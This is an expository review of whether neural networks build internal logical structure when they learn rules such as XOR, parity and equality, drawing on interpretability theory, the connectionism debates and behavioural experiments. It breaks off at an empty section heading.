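# Whether neural networks build internal logical structure when they learn simple rules, and how to test it

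## What it would mean for a network to contain a rule

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers using many adjustable settings, which a training procedure fixes from examples. No programmer writes the method a trained network uses to reach its answers, and the method is not obvious from the settings. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out this method from the trained network.

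A rule is a function, stated in terms of variables and operations such as AND, OR, NOT, equality and addition, that fixes the output for every input. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is the rule "true if exactly one of two inputs is on." A network that answers XOR correctly may compute parts of the rule, such as whether both inputs are on, and use those values to produce its answer. It may instead store the examples, answer based on similarity to them, or use a mix of shortcuts that happens to cover the cases.

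### The parts of a network

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights and biases.

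Neurons stand in layers, each of which takes its inputs from the layer before, and the activations of one layer form a list of numbers, or vector. Layers between input and output are hidden layers. Two hidden neurons are enough for XOR. Write $a$ and $b$ for the inputs, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

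With both inputs off, every value is 0. With one on, $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 0 and the output is 1. With both on, $h_1$ is 2, $h_2$ is 1 and the output is 0.

Training can find such weights automatically. It usually starts from random weights, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over the examples. The error depends only on the outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same error, even if they work differently inside.

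### Three predictors that agree in training

Suppose the training set contains every row of XOR's truth table except the one in which both inputs are on.

| a | b | In training? | Lookup table | Similarity vote | XOR rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | no entry | 1 | 0 |

The lookup table holds only the three training rows. The similarity vote finds the stored rows that differ from the input in the fewest places and returns their majority answer. For a training row, the closest stored row is the row itself, so the vote is always right. For the missing row, the closest are (0,1) and (1,0), which both have the answer 1, so the vote returns 1 where XOR gives 0. All three predictors score 100% on the training data, so training accuracy can't show which method a predictor uses.

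The missing row separates them only imperfectly, because the rule OR ("at least one input is on") also fits the three training rows and, like the similarity vote, gives 1 on the fourth. So an answer of 1 would not show that a network works by similarity, and an answer of 0 on a single row could be luck. A better test would use many held-out cases, including ones where the candidate methods give different answers.

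In the 2022 talk *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, Pavlick argues that success on unseen combinations is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to combine parts. Her example is a system trained on blue squares and red circles and then shown a blue circle. If the network places its inputs as points in a continuous space, the blue circle may land between familiar points, and the network can label it correctly without representing colour and shape separately. Conversely, a system that does combine colour with shape can misperceive the colour and give the wrong name.

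### Four claims

"The network has learned the rule" can therefore mean at least four things, in rising order of strength:

1. Agreement: the network's answers match the rule on all inputs.
2. Readability: an observer can read the rule's intermediate variables, the values it computes between input and output, from the network's activations.
3. Control: changing those variables inside the network changes the output as the rule predicts.
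4. Completeness: the weights account for the whole computation.

The two-neuron network above satisfies all four. XOR can be stated as "at least one input is on, and not both", which makes "both on" an intermediate variable. The neuron $h_2$ is 1 exactly when both inputs are on, so the variable is readable. Suppose outputs above one half count as true. Forcing $h_2$ to 1 on the input (0,1) changes the output from 1 to −1, which is false, as the rule requires when "both on" is true. Forcing $h_2$ to 0 on the input (1,1) changes the output to 2, which is true, as the rule requires when "both on" is false. The three equations list every weight, so no part of the network is left unexplained.

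A different network, with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, also computes XOR without error. Its two hidden neurons are both 0 whether the inputs are both on or both off, so no one could recover "both on" from them. Agreement therefore holds, but readability fails for the version of the rule that uses "both on" as a variable. If XOR is instead written as "a without b, or b without a", each of these two variables has its own neuron. Tests of readability and control always concern one particular decomposition of a rule, so a negative result counts only against that decomposition.

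Readability can also hold without control. Suppose we add to this last network a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ and give its connection to the output a weight of zero. An observer can read "both on" perfectly from this neuron, but its value has no effect on the output. Control doesn't guarantee completeness either. An experimenter who changes a value and sees the right effect learns that the value matters on those inputs, but not how the earlier weights produce it or whether a second route affects the output on other inputs.

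In practice, evidence can also support some of these claims while leaving others uncertain. Pavlick reports tests on image networks that learned made-up names for figures built from a shape, a layout and a type of stroke. She judged that the networks' answers followed the relevant features, that classifiers could pick out each part across different figures, and that one could remove a part while leaving the others largely intact. She marked as uncertain whether the parts caused the network's choice of name.

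### Conforming to a rule and computing with it

A planet conforms to Kepler's laws only in the sense of agreement. The line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, but nothing in the planet represents that area and uses it to determine its next position. For a network to compute with a rule, something inside it must represent the rule's variables, and its output must depend on that representation. This requires at least control.

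The psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), built a theory of language on this distinction. At the time, many linguists held that speakers store the rules of grammar in a form they cannot report. Rumelhart and McClelland proposed that a mechanism could behave lawfully without containing a rule, and they borrowed the example of a honeycomb. Its regular cells form when balls of wax press against each other, a process that contains no statement of the rule describing the comb.

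If that is right, behaviour should fit the rule only roughly, and departures from it should be informative. An earlier network of theirs had units for letters and whole words but none for spelling rules. It reproduced the finding that people perceive letters more accurately in strings that follow English spelling, such as SLET, than in random ones. But both the network and human readers showed as large a benefit for SLNT, which breaks the spelling rules, as for SLET.

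### The past-tense network

The past tense looked like a hard case for this view. Young children first say "came" and "went" correctly, then start saying "comed" and "camed", and only later return to the correct forms. In the middle period they also add "-ed" to invented verbs, so a child who learns that "rick" is an action tends to say "ricked". Psychologists took this as strong evidence that the child had acquired a rule.

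Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network with 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden layer. Each unit stood for a combination of three sound features, one from a sound in the word and one from each of its neighbours. They trained the network for 10 rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, then added 410 verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it for 190 more rounds. For about twenty rounds after the new verbs were added, regularised forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs. The correct forms then recovered, much as they do in children, and by the end of training the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

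A toy version with eight input and eight output units shows why. Its rule is to copy the active unit in each of two groups and swap the last two units. One of the eighteen possible patterns is an exception, with no swap. The network first trained on that exception and one regular pattern, and came close to getting both right. After ten rounds with all eighteen patterns, it was giving the regular answer to the exception, because in every round seventeen examples pushed the weights towards the swap and only one pushed against it. After 500 rounds, it gave the right answer nearly every time.

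The more telling test used 86 verbs that the full network had not been trained on. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense passed the experimenters' cut-off. The network never favoured the wrong variant of the regular ending (such as the "t" sound of "walked" where "d" belongs), and it produced the correct irregular forms "wept" and "clung". But it also produced "membled" as an alternative to "mailed", and "sepped" for "sipped", the latter apparently on the model of "slept" and "kept".

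A symbolic rule would not do that, because in the classical account, as McClelland and Patterson describe it, the rule adds the ending to any verb stem, whatever the verb's sound, meaning or frequency. By that standard the network fails even on agreement, and its errors follow resemblance between verbs. It is closer to the similarity vote than to the rule, with hundreds of verbs influencing each output at once through shared weights. Rumelhart and McClelland thought that neither "one large rule" nor a store of rote associations quite described the network, because similar patterns blend and reinforce one another in the same connections.

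The network showed that a system without a stored rule can produce forms like "comed" and "ricked", so such forms do not by themselves prove that a rule is stored. It could not show that children lack the rule. Its critics and admirers both took it to establish more than this. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the debate.

### Systematic recombination

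In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a different objection to connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks. They said a classical theory of the mind needs representations with parts, and processes that respond to those parts, but can do without explicit rules, so their objection was not about such rules.

"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". In the network, a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A". The classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on it, the machine writes P. The expression "A&B" contains "A" as a part, but the node labeled "A&B" does not. The node's label is only a note for the reader, and changing it does not affect how the network runs. The tape machine handles "C&D" by the same operation, while the network needs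 another connection.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument rests on what they call systematicity. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book could understand only one of them, because one can learn each line without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn infer that the two thoughts must consist of the same parts in different arrangements. A network whose nodes have no parts could represent one thought and lack the other, so on the connectionist account the regularity would be an accident.

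The weak premise is that networks have no parts of the relevant kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that a network can implement a classical architecture, so their argument applies to the networks connectionists were proposing, not to everything a network could contain. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, challenged the premise even for those networks. They replied that connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

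One of their conditions has held up better. They say that a system containing symbolic expressions counts as classical only if the structure of those expressions causes its behaviour. This is the control claim, and the silent neuron in the XOR example would not satisfy it.

### Symbols in vectors

In the 1988 paper that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky held that a network typically uses a large number of smaller units to represent what a symbolic theory represents by one symbol. He also expected the pattern of units to shift with context, so that the pattern for "coffee" in a can would differ somewhat from the pattern for "coffee" with a man. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that inference needs constant meanings. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same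 thing each time. Merely similar meanings would not guarantee the conclusion.

In 1990 Smolensky made a more exact proposal, tensor product representations, which combine a vector for each element with a vector for its position. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-authored, explains the problem this solves. If a network represents "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" gets the same sum. If it first binds each word to its position, the sums differ, but both are still built from the same vector for "cats". The two sentences therefore share parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked, in a system with no tape. The 2026 paper adds the hypothesis that ordinary networks develop such structure in training without anyone designing it in.

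Whether such a network would answer the challenge of 1988 is a separate question. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, list several networks that their designers or others had offered as answers, including Smolensky's, and find it generally unclear whether they were. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* states the underlying dilemma: a network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to the language-of-thought theory. This is a problem for someone who wants networks to replace symbols as an account of the human mind. It does not affect the study of how a given trained network works, because a network that implements the symbolic structure still contains the rule.

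### Why researchers use simple tasks

It is also undisputed that networks can implement logical operations. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) traces this agreement to 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks can implement logic gates. It is still an open question what a network learns when nobody builds the logic in. It might learn AND, OR and NOT as logicians define them, or operators that perform only some of the same functions or perform them only for some inputs. It might also use resemblance and co-occurrence, with no logic involved.

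These are much easier to tell apart when the experimenter knows the rule. Loo and colleagues use a task in which the learner must work out the meaning of a nonsense word such as "wudsy" from labelled objects. In the human experiment they based it on, the objects come in three sizes, three colours and three shapes, and "wudsy" might mean "blue or small, but not both". For a rule like this, the experimenter can write down the right answer and every intermediate value for each of the 27 kinds of object. If she also trains the network from scratch, she knows exactly which cases were in its training data. This is rarely possible with large models. As Pavlick points out, their training data is often unavailable or too big to inspect in full, so nobody can be sure that a combination is new.

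Despite these advantages, a small task has so few inputs that a network can store them all. Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to treat mental capacities as unbounded partly because this rules out storing every input-output pair. In a 27-object task, only the cases held out of training guard against such memorization.

A second difficulty is that an experimenter who supplies "blue" as a ready-made input variable has already done some of the abstraction. Loo and colleagues count hand-crafted inputs among the standing weaknesses of network models. The past-tense network's designers also chose its sound features partly so that generalisations would emerge from them.

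Small tasks are also cleaner than the domains people care about. The English past-tense rule has exceptions, and those exceptions made the past-tense network's behaviour interesting. A network trained on a noiseless truth table meets no such exceptions, and its behaviour is evidence about networks of that size trained in that way. A large language model might behave differently, and only tests on the large model can show whether it does.

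## Theory: which logical rules networks can hold and which ones training favours

Neural networks can hold nearly any logical rule, and one can prove this for a given rule by writing down suitable weights, without training a network. Proving which rule a network will learn is much harder.

### Building gates by hand

A gate is a piece of a network that computes one logical operation. The XOR networks described earlier supply two, written here with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$:

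$$\text{AND} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1), \qquad \text{XOR} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1+x_2-1$ | AND | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NOT is $1-x$, and OR is $x_1+x_2$ minus the AND gate. Feeding gates into one another gives larger formulas.

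XOR needs its hidden neurons. Suppose a network without any answers "true" whenever $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ is above zero. To compute XOR, its weights would have to satisfy

$$b\le 0,\qquad w_1+b>0,\qquad w_2+b>0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b\le 0.$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$, while adding the first and last gives $w_1+w_2+2b\le 0$, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions. Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network had no hidden layer, so training could not have taught any of its output units the XOR of two input units.

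A network with one hidden layer can reproduce any truth table. It can use one neuron for each row whose answer is true, active only on that row, and output the sum of these neurons. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+x_3-1)$ is active only on the row (1,0,1). This construction is a lookup table, so a network with enough neurons to represent any rule also has enough to memorise examples.

For XOR, this recipe gives one neuron for the row (1,0) and one for (0,1), which are exactly the two neurons of the XOR gate. With only two inputs, storing the true rows is the same computation as computing "one without the other", but on larger rules the two approaches differ. For the parity of ten bits, the lookup table needs 512 neurons, while a network that counts the bits that are on needs only ten. If $s$ is that count, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)-\cdots$ alternates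 between 0 and 1 as $s$ goes up.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) turns gate-building into a training method. Its algorithm finds a formula in AND, OR and XOR from the known rows of a truth table, then translates it gate by gate into a ReLU network that gives the same answers. These networks did better than ordinarily trained ones in several settings, including some with little data, and worse in others. A layer can also share its neurons among many ANDs, using codes like those in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025).

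Very small networks can still lack the capacity for some logical rules. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) studied networks whose neurons feed back into one another. They took all 4,096 ways of wiring four neurons and trained each on all 65,536 logical functions of four inputs, using the full truth table. Most wirings computed only a few functions perfectly, although most got a high share of rows right on the majority of functions. Some failures may come from training rather than capacity, since a wiring counted as able to compute a function only if at least one of ten training runs found it. Ordinary layered networks with enough hidden neurons can represent any logical function, so the remaining question is which functions training finds.

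### Early findings on parity and sensitivity

Parity was an early test case because knowing all but one of the relevant bits gives no information about the answer. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parities, where only $k$ of the $n$ input bits matter and the network must learn which ones. The error stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly, after a number of steps that grew roughly like $n$ to a power proportional to $k$. Their analysis showed that training gradually strengthens the weights on the relevant bits while the error still looks flat, rather than finding those bits through blind search. Accuracy alone can therefore miss a rule that the network is partway through learning.

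A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of single bits that change the answer when flipped. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that transformers, the architecture behind large language models, tend to compute functions of low average sensitivity when their weights are random. They also found that transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older type of network. XOR has an average sensitivity of 2, and OR has 1. A network with this tendency that was trained without the row where both inputs are on should therefore complete the truth table as OR.

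### The lowest-degree fit

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) makes a more exact prediction about what a network learns when training covers one part of the input space completely and leaves out the rest. Several functions can fit the seen part, and only the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

In their theory, each bit is 1 when off and −1 when on. The parity of several bits is then their product, so $x_1x_2$ is −1 when exactly one of the two bits is on. Any function of these bits can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of different bits, each multiplied by a coefficient. The function's degree is the number of bits in the largest product with a nonzero coefficient. For example, the majority vote of three bits is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$, which has degree 3.

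Suppose that the target is $x_1x_2$ and that $x_2$ is always 1 in training. On those inputs $x_1x_2$ equals $x_1$, and for any number $\alpha$ the function

$$(1-\alpha)\,x_1+\alpha\,x_1x_2$$

fits the data perfectly. The true rule has $\alpha=1$ and degree 2, and the lowest-degree fit has $\alpha=0$ and degree 1. A network that learns the lowest-degree fit simply copies $x_1$. It is right on every training input and wrong on every unseen one, where the target is $-x_1$.

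The lowest-degree fit puts as little weight as possible on the highest-degree products, then as little as possible on the next highest, and so on. Abbe and colleagues measure weight by the sum of squared coefficients, which makes this fit unique.

The same principle predicts what a network will output for the missing row of XOR, (−1,−1). On the other three rows, the product $x_1x_2$ equals $x_1+x_2-1$, which has degree 1. On the missing row, this sum is −3, while XOR gives 1. If the sign decides the answer, the network outputs "true", as OR and the similarity vote do. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, tested this with a standard transformer, which got 100% of the seen cases and 0% of the unseen ones right in all five runs.

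Three-bit parity with one row missing goes the same way. The derivation here is this text's own arithmetic. Leave out the row on which all three bits are −1, and let

$$E(x)=(1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3).$$

This is 0 on the seven seen rows and 8 on the missing one, so every function that fits the seen rows has the form $x_1x_2x_3+cE(x)$ for some number $c$. Multiplying out $E$ gives a term $-x_1x_2x_3$, so the degree-3 term has coefficient $1-c$. It cancels only when $c=1$, which leaves

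$$1-x_1-x_2-x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3.$$

On the missing row this equals 7, but the parity there is −1. The sign is wrong whichever row is missing. With $n$ bits, cancelling the top term changes the value on the missing row from the correct value $v$ to $-(2^n-1)v$.

One task in Ma and colleagues' experiments contains this case. The target is a sum of fifteen three-bit products, and training leaves out every input whose first three bits are all −1. Their standard transformer was right on about 94% of seen inputs and 4% of unseen ones. As with XOR, such failures don't necessarily mean the network memorised its training data, because a simpler rule gives the same wrong answers.

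### What the theorems assume

The main theorem of Abbe and colleagues concerns a random features model, a network whose hidden neurons keep their random starting weights while training adjusts only the output weights. It assumes that:

- the target depends on a fixed number of bits, while the total number of input bits grows without limit;
- the number of hidden neurons also grows without limit;
- training minimises squared error, starting from output weights of zero;
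- the neurons' activation function can express products of every degree the target needs.

Under these conditions, the network's function approaches the lowest-degree fit.

The proof depends on how large the output weights must be to build each product of input bits. With $d$ input bits, a product of $k$ bits typically has a squared coefficient of about $d^{-k}$ in a random neuron, so building it from random neurons takes output weights with a squared size of at least about $d^k$. Training from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data, so it avoids a high-degree product whenever a lower-degree one fits as well. This preference is weaker with ReLU, and with the activation $z^2$ single bits have no advantage over products of two.

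The two other theorems cover linear networks, which have no ReLU or similar function between layers and so can't compute XOR. Both assume a linear target, one input stuck at 1 during training, and very small starting weights. The first covers networks in which each input has its own chain of weights. The second covers fully connected two-layer networks and also assumes that the second layer starts with larger weights than the first. In both cases, the stuck input has almost no effect on the trained network's output.

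So none of these theorems covers a network that can compute XOR and also learns its hidden neurons, the kind that could build a rule's intermediate variables during training. The evidence for those networks is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on targets with 15 input bits, including XOR with a missing row, and averaged ten runs. The coefficient of $x_1x_2$ was close to zero, as the theory predicts. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain layered networks described earlier, showed the same preference more weakly and kept part of the high-degree term.

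### Where the preference weakens or changes

Irrelevant input bits can change which rule a transformer learns. When Abbe and colleagues trained one on four-bit parity with one bit held fixed and no other inputs, it came close to learning the true rule. When they added a few irrelevant bits, it learned the lowest-degree fit instead. This complicates the use of toy tasks, since many have no irrelevant inputs.

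The transformer's design also matters. Some transformers let each position collect information only from earlier positions. When one such design, without explicit position information, was trained on $x_1x_2$ with the first bit stuck, the average $\alpha$ was 0.55. On unseen inputs, that gives an output of about $-0.1$ times the free bit, which has the correct sign but is close to zero. For most other placements of the two bits, $\alpha$ stayed near zero.

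*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports a clear exception. A transformer was trained to compute the AND of 20 bits, with the last five bits always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit ignores those five bits and would miss every unseen case in which one of them is 0. The trained transformer got all the unseen cases right. The paper conjectures that transformers favour short programs built from operations that attention performs easily, and that searching all the bits for a 0 is simpler than searching only the first fifteen. Nobody has a practical way to find the shortest program for a given training set. Abbe and colleagues replied that such results seem to be boundary cases, in which every input bit matters to the target.

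The theory also assumes on-off inputs. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) studied inputs that can take more than two values. Random features models still learn the lowest-degree fit when the values are encoded as evenly spaced points on a circle, but neither they nor transformers necessarily do when the values are encoded as integers.

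A preference for low-degree solutions can also help a network. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) considers observed bits that derive from a smaller number $d$ of underlying variables. Any task on those bits then has a solution of degree at most $d$, however many bits there are, so a network with this preference can exploit the hidden structure.

The tendency to learn low-degree functions also suggests a better way to train networks on parity. If the training inputs have at most $r$ bits equal to −1, a function of degree at most $r$ fits all of them, and a network will tend to learn that function instead of the full parity. Abbe and colleagues therefore started training an MLP on inputs with few −1s and added inputs with more of them in stages. The MLP learned the parity of 30 bits, but without the staging it failed even with 100,000 examples.

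Ma and colleagues changed which rule training favours by adding a mask to the attention step. The mask is a table of adjustable numbers that starts out favouring the positions the rule combines. On XOR with the missing row, it raised accuracy on unseen cases from 0% to 100%. When they instead built the same attention pattern into the transformer's ordinary starting weights, training erased it and accuracy stayed at 0%. The standard transformer therefore failed because training favoured a different rule, not because it couldn't represent the right one. But the experimenters had to know which bits interact before they could design the mask, so the network didn't learn that part of the rule from the training data.

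### Learning richness

The lowest-degree results predict a network's answers but reveal little about its hidden neurons. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) presents a theory that covers both for the task of judging whether two objects are the same.

In this setting, each object is a list of $d$ random numbers. The network is an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and its input is two objects side by side. Training uses pairs drawn from only $L$ different objects. The test uses entirely new objects, so memorising the training objects does not help.

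Tong and Pehlevan first built a solution by hand with four hidden neurons. If $S(z)$ is the sum of the numbers in object $z$, the network's output is

$$|S(z_1)+S(z_2)|-\rho\,|S(z_1)-S(z_2)|,$$

and a positive output means "same". Two neurons compute each absolute value, and the second pair has the same form as the XOR gate, applied to sums instead of bits. When the objects are identical, the second term vanishes and the output is positive. When they differ, the output is negative with probability $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, which is 50% for $\rho=1$ and about 94% for $\rho=10$. So the solution is only approximate, but it doesn't refer to any particular object. Its sign in the weights is that each hidden neuron treats the two objects either identically or in exactly opposite ways.

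Whether training finds such weights depends on what Tong and Pehlevan call learning richness, which is how much the hidden activations change during training. They control it by dividing the network's output by a number $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is very small, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the hidden neurons stay almost as random as they began. This regime is called lazy learning, and rich learning occurs when $\gamma$ is near 1, where the weights have to move much further and the hidden neurons adapt to the task.

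A lazy network classifies a new pair roughly by a weighted vote of the training pairs, using a measure of similarity fixed by its random starting weights. This is close to the similarity vote described earlier. The random features model is an extreme case of a lazy network. A lazy network can also use more than its memory of the training pairs, because matching and non-matching pairs differ in their overall statistics. For instance, the sum of all the numbers in a pair has twice the variance when the objects match.

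For rich learning, Tong and Pehlevan proved that the solution with the widest average margin between the two classes has identical or opposite weights, like the hand-built network. The proof replaces ReLU with squaring, fixes the output weights at 1 and −1 in equal numbers, gives every hidden neuron's weights the same size, and lets the numbers of training pairs and objects go to infinity. They didn't prove that training reaches this solution, but inferred it from earlier theory on rich networks. They also used a separate heuristic argument to estimate test accuracy at about 91% with three training objects and 97% with five, whatever the length of the lists.

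Their theorem for lazy learning assumes an infinitely wide ReLU network and gives an upper limit on its test error that shrinks like $\exp(-L/d^2)$, where $L$ is the number of training objects and $d$ is how many numbers describe each object. Doubling $d$ may therefore require up to four times as many training objects. Because this is only an upper limit, a lazy network may need fewer.

The simulations matched both parts of the theory. Rich networks learned from far fewer training objects than lazy networks, and the length of the lists made no difference to the rich networks. Their weights took on the identical-or-opposite form, while lazy networks showed no clear structure of this kind.

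Tong and Pehlevan then tested networks on images. On pairs of random bit patterns, a rich network trained on enough patterns recognised new matches perfectly even in larger images, while lazier networks got worse as the images grew. On shapes made of five squares, where "same" allowed for rotation, rich networks again did better, though their accuracy fell somewhat with image size. In the third task, networks judged whether two photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard image collection, belonged to the same class, and the test used new classes. Richer networks tended to do better, but the richest one did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suggest that it may have overfitted to individual training images. If so, a network whose hidden neurons adapt strongly can learn the examples instead of the rule.

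## Behavioural tests: cases where the rule and similarity give different answers

A behavioural test compares a network's answers with the rule's answers on cases left out of training. The test is informative only on cases where a vote among similar training examples, or a simpler rule, would give a different answer from the rule. A good test therefore depends mostly on choosing which cases to leave out.

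### Infants and three-syllable patterns

Much of the argument about networks and abstract rules goes back to an experiment on infants. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus and colleagues (1999) played 16 infants about two minutes of synthesised speech. Some infants heard sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and the others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". In the test, a loudspeaker behind a flashing light played sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and the experimenters timed how long each infant looked towards the light.

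Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the sentence broke the pattern they had heard. The average was 9.0 seconds, compared with 6.3 when the sentence followed the pattern. They could not have done this by learning which syllables tend to follow which, because they had heard none of the test syllables before.

The infants could still have picked up something simpler than the pattern. Some of the ABA training sentences had a voiced consonant, then an unvoiced one, then a voiced one, and so did "wo fe wo". Marcus and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with syllables that removed this cue, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the sentences that broke the pattern. The infants might also have noticed only the doubled syllable, which ABB has and ABA lacks. A third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both have a doubled syllable, and all 16 infants looked longer at the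 unfamiliar pattern. The researchers conceded in a note that an infant who attended only to the last two syllables could still tell these two patterns apart.

Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They also simulated a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries its hidden activations forward to the next. It could not tell the two kinds of test sentence apart. They attributed this failure to training, which adjusts the connections for each word separately, so nothing the network learns about "ga" carries over to "wo". Their notes limit the claim more than people often realise, saying that the result depends on how the inputs encode the words and that networks with explicit machinery for variables might succeed.

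The evidence on infants has since weakened. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, tested 96 infants in four laboratories with the original recordings and method, and found no difference in looking time. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories and found strong evidence of no effect. Only one of the 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning when analysed alone. Dozens of other studies had reported the effect, so the question may still be open, but it is no longer safe to assume that infants pass a test that networks fail.

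### Equality between new objects

Testing with entirely new objects is still a good way to examine a network. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, accepted that the networks in the earlier debate had failed and traced the failure to their inputs. Those networks had one input unit for each object or for each property. The standard training step changes the weight from input unit $i$ to hidden neuron $j$ by

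$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\delta_j\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of the input unit, $\delta_j$ measures how the error depends on the neuron, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If an object never occurs in training, its unit is always 0, so the weights leading from it keep their random starting values. The network's answer for that object is then arbitrary.

Geiger and colleagues instead represented each object by a list of random numbers, so that every input unit was active in training. With such inputs, a single hidden layer can compute equality exactly. Write the two objects as $a$ and $b$. For each place $i$ in the lists, one hidden neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i-b_i)$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i-a_i)$. The sum over all the neurons is

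$$\sum_i |a_i-b_i|,$$

which is 0 only when the objects are identical. Each pair of neurons is the XOR gate described earlier, applied to numbers instead of bits.

Training also found a good solution. The network had 100 hidden neurons and took as input objects described by ten numbers each. On pairs of entirely new objects, it did better than chance almost at once and was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. Geiger and colleagues graphed the best of many training settings, so the result shows what such a network can learn but not how reliably it does so.

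Passing this test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lazy networks Tong and Pehlevan studied can also judge new objects well after training on enough others. The number of training objects they need grows at most as the square of the list length. In Geiger and colleagues' task that square is 100, and a thousand random pairs contain many more objects than that, so a lazy network might do well.

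Geiger and colleagues also returned to the ABA pattern, training an LSTM on all 380 ABA sequences from a vocabulary of 20 items, with no examples of wrong sequences. An ordinary language model picks its next word from a fixed list, so it cannot output a word that was not in its training data. They instead had the network output a list of numbers, and took the nearest item in the combined old and new vocabularies as its choice. Given a new first item $x$, the network had to continue with any other item and then return to $x$. It learned to do this, but only after tens of thousands of training examples, counting repeats, whereas the infants in Marcus and colleagues' study heard 16 sentences three times each.

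A harder task uses two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if exactly one does. This is the negation of XOR, applied to two intermediate variables, "the first two objects are equal" and "the last two objects are equal". A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples, while one with two hidden layers needed a little over 20,000.

In a final experiment, Geiger and colleagues took a network trained only on simple equality and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to the two resulting lists of hidden activations. With no further training, it did better than chance on the harder task, and within 2,000 examples it was nearly perfect. But the experimenters had supplied the decomposition by wiring the copies together, so this success isn't evidence that training discovers it.

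### The same problems, sampled differently

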